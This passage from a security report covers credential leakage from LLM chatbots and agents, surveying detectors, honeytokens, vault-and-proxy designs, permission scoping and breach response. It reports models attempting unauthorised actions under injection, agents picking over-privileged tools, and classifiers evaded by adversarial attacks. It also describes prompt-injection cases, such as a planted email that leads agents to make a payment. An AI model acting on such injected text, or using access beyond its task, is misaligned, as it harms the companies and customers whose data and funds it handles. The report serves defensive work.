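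That result is clear but limited, because the researchers deliberately chose a domain that no sensible allowlist would include. The EchoLeak, SearchLeak and Antigravity attacks all got past allowlists by using services that were on them. The block on suspicious addresses also had an easier test, because the researchers' attack address contained one of the words it looked for.

The results for the keyword and randomness filters are hard to interpret, so they are weak evidence that content filters stop theft. Both filters examine a request after the model has written it, so they shouldn't affect how often the model tries to send one. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23% with the keyword filter and to zero with the randomness filter. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when a filter is active, but they don't explain how information about the filter would reach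 the model.

### When a secret no longer matches

An application that has the text of its secrets can search each reply for them. Deep and colleagues planted three secrets in a system prompt and added a filter that blocked any reply containing text from that prompt. They recorded no leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks each, although their attacker had eventually defeated every defence that relied on the model.

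The test recorded zero leaks, but it can't show that no secret got out, because the program that scored the attacks, like the filter, searched for exact copies of the secrets. If the model had revealed a secret in altered form, the filter could have let it through and the scoring program could have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. Their filter is still worth having because it reliably stops exact copies.

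A pattern generally matches only text in the expected format, so a detector can miss a credential that the model has altered or split across several messages, whether by accident or in an attack. In the *REDACT* tests, Presidio found only 2% of partial personal details and 7% of disguised ones.

Language models handled the partial details more reliably. But Larson and Leach cite an evaluation by Xu and colleagues (2026) in which several language models did worse than a pattern-based detector at finding Social Security numbers.

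### Reading the model's internal activity

Another approach is to look for signs of theft before the model has written anything. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) built a prototype with three detectors, one of which examines the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer calculates for every token.

The detector uses the activations for the last tokens of the prompt. Those tokens come after both the secret and the user's request, so their activations can reflect both. The model processes text in order, so the secret's own activations would be useless because they can't reflect a request that comes later.

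For each layer, the detector measures how far the activations are from their usual values:

*d* = √ Σ (*zᵢ* − *μᵢ*)² / *σᵢ*²

Here *zᵢ* is one of the numbers for the current prompt, *μᵢ* is its average over 500 harmless prompts, and *σᵢ*² is its variance over those prompts. Dividing by the variance prevents numbers that always fluctuate from dominating the result. A prompt with exactly average activations scores 0, and prompts with unusual activations score higher. A small neural network then combines the scores from the last quarter of the layers to determine whether to raise an alarm.

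Chauhan and Revankar compared this detector with four that examine the model's written output. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and prompts kept out of the detector's training.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text matching | 0.73 | 0.51 | 8% |
| Approximate text matching | 0.80 | 0.62 | 11% |
| Comparison of meaning | 0.90 | 0.79 | 9% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 0.85 | 0.73 | 18% |
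| Activation detector | 0.998 | 0.990 | 1.5% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The activation detector also kept working when the attack asked for the secret in an altered form, a change that made several of the text detectors less accurate.

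These scores are probably higher than a company would see in practice. The researchers knew where the credentials were in each prompt, which a company often won't. The detector also learned to tell prompts that seek credentials from harmless ones, which is easier than detecting whether a credential leaked. Chauhan and Revankar call the results preliminary and say other researchers need to replicate them.

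The detector also needs access to the model's internals. A company has that access if it runs an open model on its own servers. If it uses a closed model through a provider's API, the provider would have to run the detector.

### Planting fake credentials

Chauhan and Revankar's second detector uses *honeytokens*, fake credentials that a company plants so that their appearance or use reveals a theft. The fakes must look real to be useful, so the researchers counted how often characters follow one another in each type of credential and generated fakes with similar patterns. They added random noise to the counts to limit how much any real credential could influence the fakes. They also set the alarm threshold from the detector's scores on harmless replies rather than by hand.

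If a thief takes one credential at random from those the model can see, the probability of detection is:

*P* = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

If one credential leaks, chosen at random from *k* honeytokens and *m* real credentials, and the detector misses a leaked honeytoken with probability *β*, the probability of detecting the leak is *k*/(*k* + *m*) × (1 − *β*). With four honeytokens, one real key and a 1% miss rate, this is 4/5 × 0.99, or 79%. Nine honeytokens would raise it to 89%, but no number of honeytokens could raise it above 99% at that miss rate.

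The assumption of a random choice matters because, if the context window shows which key the application really uses, a thief can ignore the fakes and the probability can fall to zero. In the prototype, the software that runs the tools holds the real credentials and the model sees only fakes, so *m* is 0 and the formula gives 99%, and the thief gets nothing useful anyway.

The detector made no mistakes in what Chauhan and Revankar describe as a small set of scenarios. In a larger and more informative test on public collections of prompt injection attacks, a detector that looked only for the planted credentials caught 30% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. Honeytoken alerts are therefore worth investigating immediately, but the absence of an alert is little evidence that no attack occurred.

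### Adding up small leaks

The prototype's third detector looks for secrets that leak a little at a time. A trained scoring program compares each reply with the application's real secrets and with 16 sets of decoys. It then divides a total of 1 among the 17 sets according to how well each fits the reply. If the real set's share is *p*, the reply's score is:

*s* = log₂(17 × *p*)

A reply that reveals nothing should fit all 17 sets equally well, so *p* is 1/17 and the score is 0. If the reply fits only the real secrets, *p* is 1 and the score is about 4.09 bits, the maximum. The detector adds up the scores over the conversation and blocks the reply when the total reaches a limit, which was 10 bits in the main test. It therefore can't block anything before the third reply, even if the first contains a whole password. Chauhan and Revankar rely on the other two detectors to catch large leaks.

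The test used 50 invented 20-turn conversations, each with four to eight attempts to extract part of a secret. The detector caught 90% of the conversations, typically around the ninth turn, and blocked no harmless ones. Llama Guard, which judged each turn separately, caught 12%. A honeytoken detector caught 6%, and exact text matching caught none.

With only 50 conversations, a result of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 96%. Most of the missed attacks were in conversations that ended before the total reached the limit. A real deployment would also need to carry each user's total over between sessions, which the prototype doesn't do.

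The complete prototype detected 94% of single-message attacks in the public collections, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Without access to the model's activations, it detected 71%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. A filter on incoming text detected 60%, with 15% false positives, and a filter on outgoing text detected 55%, with 8%.

None of these tests covered credentials in the arguments of tool calls, which Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot. The data in *Silent Egress* leaked through those arguments, so the better detectors in these tests remain untested against that attack.

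### Nine real alerts among a thousand

IssueGuard's precision fell when real secrets were rarer, and the same effect can make a detector almost unusable on a company's chats. If a company's chatbots write a million responses in a month and ten of them leak a credential, a detector with 90% recall catches nine. With a 0.1% false-positive rate, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless responses.

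The security team then gets about 1,009 alerts, and nine of them (0.9%) are real. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all takes 168 hours, about a month's work for one analyst.

Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that caught all ten leaks would still raise 1,000 false alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%. Chauhan and Revankar's complete prototype would raise about 18,000 false alerts on the same million responses.

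*WildCode Revisited* (2025) used patterns to look for credentials in real conversations about code between ChatGPT and its users. The patterns flagged 1,380 conversations, many of them because ChatGPT had written a placeholder for the user to replace. A classifier reduced these to 209, and manual checks found real secrets in 111 of them. Precision was therefore 53% with the classifier and, if the classifier discarded no real secrets, about 8% with the patterns alone. The study reports no full manual check of the 1,171 discarded conversations, so the classifier's recall is unknown.

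Before that, the classifier had correctly labelled 99.7% of a set of artificial examples. At that accuracy, it would have let through about three false matches from the real conversations, but it let through 98. A company should therefore be wary of an accuracy figure that comes only from artificial data.

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) compared detectors of personal data. Hsu and Berlin used 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations to set each detector's thresholds, so that it wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of them for any one type of data. They then measured recall on two other datasets. On the multilingual one, their own detector found 98% of credit card numbers and 92% of Social Security numbers, while a detector from NVIDIA found 69% and 49%. OpenAI's Privacy Filter did best on phone numbers, with 95%.

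As with Privacy Filter's earlier test, the figures depend heavily on the definition of personal data. Hsu and Berlin, who work for Cisco's AI security business, had relabelled the test data under their own definitions. Scored against the original labels, the same output from their detector had a recall of only 24% for Social Security numbers. Many of the original labels marked numbers with no surrounding words to identify them, so the new labels are arguably fairer, but they also match the way Hsu and Berlin trained their detector.

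The 0.1% limit also applied to each type separately, so a company that looked for all 12 types could get false alerts on up to 1.2% of conversations. None of the 12 types is a credential, so the study doesn't show how well these detectors would find passwords or keys.

### What context does for precision

A detector can discard some false matches by using more context than the words next to them. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* tested this on 66 tables. The language model Qwen3 14B first flagged every column that appeared to contain a type of personal data, with a precision of 57% and a recall of 97%. It then rechecked each flagged column using the whole table, which might show, for example, that a column's addresses belonged to offices. Precision rose to 73%, and recall fell to 94%.

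The second look reduced recall more with another model, Gemma 3 12B, from 94% to 81%, but raised precision from 49% to 75%. Google's detector, which can't consider the whole table, had a precision of 53% and a recall of 63%. The researchers had set its threshold above the default, which probably reduced its recall.

For a chatbot, the most useful context may be the application's purpose, as in the Contoso alert. A team that knows which application produced each alert can start with the applications that should never display a credential.

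Context can also show where leaks are most likely. Suppose the company in the earlier example has scanned its documents, and all ten leaks occur among 20,000 responses that used documents known to contain credentials. If the team applied the same detector only to those responses, the team would get nine real alerts and about 20 false ones, so 31% of the alerts would be real. That share is higher than before only because leaks are fifty times more common in the text the detector examines. The team would still need another way to catch leaks elsewhere, such as a key that an employee pastes into a chat.

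### Several detectors together

Vendors often recommend combining defences. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* describes content checks that work alongside bot detection and rate limits. Hsu and Berlin suggest running their small, fast detector on all traffic and a slower, more expensive one only on what the first one flags. They also warn against relying on their detector alone.

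The benefit depends on how a company combines the detectors. Suppose it has two, each with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and their mistakes are unrelated. If an alarm from either is enough, together they catch 99% of leaks but wrongly flag about 0.2% of harmless responses. If both must raise an alarm, they catch only 81% of leaks. In the earlier example, requiring both would produce about eight real alerts and one false one in a million responses.

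Detectors often make the same mistakes. Two detectors that look for the same format will both miss an altered key, and two that examine only the reply will both miss data sent through a tool call. A company gains more from a second detector that examines something the first does not, such as the destination of outgoing requests.

Deep and colleagues provide some evidence that combining defences helps even when each is weak. When they used all their defences except the filter on replies, 23 of 5,000 attacks still extracted something, but none of those replies contained an exact copy of a secret. Each of these defences had eventually failed when used alone.

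### Independent tests of the cloud tools

We found no independent test of how well the Microsoft, Google and Amazon guardrails catch leaked secrets, though testers have compared these products in other ways. Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* tests Bedrock Guardrails, Azure Content Safety and Model Armor on a set of prompts, about a third of them malicious. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares how often three large cloud platforms block harmless prompts and let harmful ones through. A guardrail that sorts prompts well could still miss a database password in a reply.

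The closest evidence, like Larson and Leach's test on scanned documents, concerns personal data. *Can Zero-Shot Commercial APIs Deliver Regulatory-Grade Clinical Text DeIdentification?* (2025) reports a test on medical text in which Microsoft's Azure service found 93% of identification numbers and Amazon's found 86%. Both found fewer than half of patients' ages. The company behind the test sells a rival product, which ranked first in it.

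Testers can't always get access to the products. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) identified 13 security tools for LLM applications in 2024 but tested only seven, mostly open-source tools and trial versions. Its test set contained more malicious prompts than harmless ones. According to the study, this imbalance largely explains some tools' high accuracy. In real traffic, harmless prompts usually outnumber malicious ones.

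Measuring recall is difficult even with full access, because the tester has to know about every secret in the data. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) describes a test set of 194 credentials from live web applications. A language model searched the code first, and an analyst then found 27 credentials that it had missed. Any credentials that both the model and the analyst missed would not count against the scanners being tested.

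A company can't measure recall from its own alerts either, because a missed leak produces no alert. It may not even leave an audit record, as the gaps in Copilot's logs showed. The company can get a rough estimate by giving a test copy of its chatbot fake versions of the kinds of credentials it uses, asking the chatbot for them, and counting how many of the leaks trigger an alert.

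## Keeping credentials away from the model and responding to a leak

A detector can find a credential only after the credential appears in the text it scans. A company can avoid part of this problem by never giving the model the credential. The billing chatbot needs to open tickets, but the model that writes them doesn't need the ticket system's key.

### How a request gets its key

The model can specify which service to use, and trusted software that the model cannot access can add the credential to the request. The company keeps its keys in a *vault*, a protected store that the agent cannot open. Kenney and colleagues call the vault's entry for each service a *connector*. It contains the service's address, the key, and a setting for where the key goes in a request.

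When an employee asks the billing chatbot to open a ticket, the request could work like this:

1. The model writes a tool call that names the ticket connector and gives the ticket's title and text, but no key.
2. The application passes the call to a *proxy*, a program that forwards requests. The proxy runs outside the environment where the agent's code runs.
3. The proxy checks that the chatbot may use this connector and that the request is going to the connector's address.
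4. The proxy takes the key from the vault, adds it to the request and sends the request to the ticket system.
5. The ticket system returns the new ticket's number, and the proxy passes it back to the application, which adds it to the context window.

An attacker who takes over the conversation can't make the model repeat this key, because it was never in the context window. It isn't in the agent's files or environment variables either.

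Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar change to the company's service for running agents. Code written by Claude used to run in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only needed a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic decided against relying on tokens with fewer permissions, because that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with them. It now keeps the tokens for outside tools in a vault, and a proxy calls the tools.

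*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a proxy for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit had found 12 API keys in one agent's shell settings, and any program on another agent's machine could read that agent's credentials file. The proxy holds the keys and limits the frequency and size of each agent's requests, which could slow a bulk theft.

A vault protects only the keys that the company puts in it. If the billing password is also on a wiki page, the chatbot can still retrieve it from there. Employees can also still paste keys into the chat. Kenney and colleagues recommend blocking recognisable credentials in chat input and offering a one-click way to set up a connector instead. The detector that this blocking depends on will miss some ordinary passwords.

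### Sixteen checks on one vault

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on Corvic Security Vault, which their employer makes. They put test code in the isolated environment where an agent's code would run and gave it one connector at a time, either for GitHub or for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They wrote down the expected result of each check in advance.

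The GitHub connector worked. The test code asked GitHub which account it was using, and GitHub answered, although the code had supplied no key. Kenney and colleagues then looked for the key in several places:

- The environment variables contained no credentials, and none of the 12 common credential files they looked for existed.
- The request that the code had prepared contained no key, so the vault must have added it later.
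- Websites that send back whatever they receive returned no key.
- OpenAI's service rejected a request because it had no key, so the vault had not sent GitHub's key there.
- The code could not reach the addresses where programs on Google's and Amazon's servers normally get temporary cloud credentials.

All 16 checks, across seven areas, had the expected security outcome. However, the FRED connector did not work because it was set up to send the key in a request header, while FRED requires it in the web address. FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored security separately from whether a connector worked, so this failure did not affect the 16 results. No key leaked, but a company that moves its keys into a vault would need to test every connector.

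The failure also makes the FRED experiment weaker evidence that the vault keeps keys away from other websites. No FRED request succeeded, so the experiment didn't confirm that the vault was adding a usable key. The GitHub experiment is more convincing because its successful request showed that the vault was adding one.

The product's makers ran sixteen checks on two connectors. The results show that the design can work but not how often it would fail, and Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. They did not test redirects, which send a request to another address, or a compromised service that returns the key it receives. They also did not test the vault with an agent under a prompt injection attack.

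### Misusing access without stealing a key

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes two threats that call for different defences. In token theft, an attacker copies a credential and uses it from somewhere else. In a *confused deputy* attack, an attacker uses text to manipulate an agent into misusing its legitimate access. A vault makes token theft much harder but does little to stop a confused deputy attack.

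*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one of the emails contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't mention that the user only wanted a summary. The finance agent's tool has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can check which program made the request, but it can't detect that a stranger's email caused it.

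Kenney and colleagues' risk ratings reflect this limit. They scored each threat out of 25, based on likelihood and impact. In their judgement, the vault lowers the score for keys pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the score for connectors with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. The score for prompt injection falls from 25 to 12.

Software for building agents often leaves this risk to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checked whether the details of each call, such as the recipient of a payment, were allowed. In a LangChain demonstration with a simulated shop, a call to send the shop's income to an attacker's account went through.

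Mellafe Zuvic then added ScopeGate, a program that checks each call against rules the model can't change, such as a list of verified accounts. It blocked the same call and all 48 others in a set designed to get past it. The set had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was not a number. These results come from the program's developer, but the design has a clear advantage because an injection can change what the model asks for without changing the list of verified accounts.

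The choice of model also matters. In a related test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action in an average of 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. The test took place in a sealed environment and measured attempts, not successful thefts. Companies are likely to use cheaper models for large numbers of routine requests, so checking each call may be most useful for those requests.

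Such checks work best when the company can list the correct values. It is easy to write a rule that requires the billing chatbot to open tickets in one particular project, but much harder to write one that determines whether a ticket's text contains something its readers shouldn't see.

### Permissions, destinations, approval and expiry

Four other measures each limit a different stage of a theft.

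| Measure | Stage it limits | In the billing example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Retrieving data | The chatbot can read export logs but not customers' bank details | Some legitimate tasks fail |
| Approved destinations | Sending data out | The chatbot can contact only the ticket system and the model provider | Somebody has to maintain the list |
| Human approval | Carrying out a risky action | An employee confirms any ticket that contractors can read | Work stops while the agent waits |
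| Short-lived tokens | Using a stolen credential later | A token for the ticket system expires after an hour | Programs have to renew their tokens |

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of narrow permissions at an invented company with six departments. Each of the company's 15 permissions was worth one to three points depending on its risk, for a total of 31. Limiting an agent to its department's permissions removed 8.65 points on average, or 27.9%. Noyan then added a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions the task needed. Together, the two limits removed 84.4% of the points.

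The system left 23% of the tasks without at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should keep this below 10%. The 84.4% includes permissions that the system removed by mistake, so it overstates the benefit. An attacker who can influence the task description may also be able to obtain more permissions.

A company can't rely on an agent to choose a limited tool when a more powerful one is also available. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose a tool with more access than they needed in over 30% of cases. The company therefore has to remove the powerful tool when the agent doesn't need it. Microsoft recommends a list of allowed tools for agents that use MCP.

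Lists of approved destinations worked well in Lan and colleagues' experiment, but real attacks have sent data through services on such lists. Maiti gave each type of agent its own list; the operations agents, for example, could contact only Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. People outside the company also use Slack and Telegram, so the proxy would need to check the recipient of each message as well as the service. Maiti notes that the lists need updating when services change their network addresses, and that developers need exceptions when an agent has to contact somewhere new. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

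A proxy can make these lists more effective. In PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork, the agent used the attacker's key to upload files to an approved Anthropic address. A proxy that replaced every key with the company's own would probably have sent the files to the company's account instead.

Human approval can stop a harmful action, but only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

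The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support a new default setting, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In a separate test by the safety organisation Apollo Research, it missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it, even after Anthropic improved it.

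A company can make approval more useful by asking for it less often. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of them probably want a different plan, but they also seem to read plans more carefully. Kenney and colleagues recommend requiring approval for actions such as bulk exports, deletions, publication outside the company and changes to permissions. For the billing chatbot, the prompt should show the ticket's full text and who will be able to read it, because an employee can't judge the risk from "Open ticket?" alone.

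If an attacker obtains a token, narrow permissions limit what the attacker can reach with it, and a short lifetime limits how long it works. But even a one-hour token may last long enough for an attacker to copy a customer database, and an attacker who still controls the agent can keep using the agent as it gets new tokens. Short-lived tokens also have to be renewed during long jobs, such as a nightly export, and the renewal can fail partway through.

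Some software doesn't work without permanent keys. Microsoft recommends turning off key access for Azure's AI services and having programs sign in through Entra ID, its sign-in service, with managed identities instead of shared keys. But it warns that Azure OpenAI Studio, which developers use for building and testing, stops working without key access.

### Responding to an exposed database password

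Suppose the company has not adopted these measures, and Defender reports a database password in one of the billing chatbot's replies. The alert identifies the data store that the reply drew on, and the analyst traces the password to a wiki page.

The analyst must first confirm that the exposure is real. If the page contains only a placeholder such as "your-password-here", the alert is false. The analyst shouldn't test the password by logging in, because that would add a suspicious-looking login to the records the team is about to examine. The database's owner can check whether the password is current. If nobody can tell quickly, the team should replace it anyway, since an unnecessary change usually does much less harm than leaving a thief with access.

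The next step is to identify the leaked credential. The page shows that the password belongs to an account called "billing_export". The owner should know what that account can read and which programs use it, but may have forgotten some. The database's login records can show which other servers have used the account recently.

The team can then revoke and replace the password. If there is no sign of misuse, it can create a new account with only the permissions that the export needs, switch the programs to it, and disable the old account the same day. If a stranger has already logged in, the team should disable the old account immediately, even though the export will fail until somebody fixes it. Changing a password often doesn't disconnect people who are already logged in, so the team also needs to end any open sessions. It should store the new password in a vault rather than the wiki.

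Replacing the password doesn't undo what a thief has already done, so the team has to check how the account has been used since the exposure began, which may have been long before the alert. If the page's history shows that somebody added the password in March, anyone who could open the page or ask the chatbot about it has had access to the password since then. The export job logs in once a night from one server, so any other login should stand out. The team should check what the unfamiliar sessions read and whether they created new accounts, which would keep working after the password changed. If the login records go back only to June, the team can't rule out misuse between March and June.

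Before deleting anything, the team should save the evidence it needs in a store that few people can open. It can then remove the password from the wiki page, the page's earlier versions, the search index, the chat history, and any logs or traces that contain it. Removing these copies is less urgent than disabling the account, because they give no access to the database once the account is disabled, but it is still worthwhile in case somebody used the same password for another system.

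The team also needs to find out who received the password. The alert may identify the employee who asked the question, but the chatbot may have revealed the password in earlier conversations that the detector missed. The team can search for other replies that used the same page, then check those conversations for links, images and tool calls that could have sent the password outside the company. If an instruction hidden in a document caused the leak, the team has to remove that document too.

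The team should close the account before finishing the investigation, because a thief can use the password while the team is still finding out who has it.

### When the leak contains personal data

If a chatbot gives one customer another customer's name, address and account number, the company can't undo the leak by changing a password. It can correct the chatbot's access rights, delete the copies it controls and ask the recipient to delete theirs. It may also have to report the leak.

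In the European Union, Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation responsible for personal data to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The organisation doesn't have to do so if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If it takes longer than 72 hours to notify the authority, it must explain the delay.

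The European Data Protection Board's *Personal data breaches* includes accidental loss and unauthorised disclosure in its definition of a breach, so the chatbot's mistake could count even if the customer who received the data had asked an innocent question. If the risk to the people affected is high, the company must also inform them, as Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains.

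The deadline leaves little time to investigate. A company that becomes aware of a breach at 4 p.m. on Friday has until 4 p.m. on Monday, and must judge the risk by then from whatever records it has. If it logged neither the users nor the contents of conversations, it may not know how many customers the leak affected.

A leaked password can also lead to a personal data breach. If database records show that a stranger used the billing password to read customer accounts, the company has to replace the password and assess the risk to those customers. The company has a much stronger case that customers are not at risk if complete login records show that nobody misused the password.

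The 72-hour limit remains in force until a new law takes effect, but it may change. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that on 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a negotiating position that would extend the limit to 96 hours. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations on the final law can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position.
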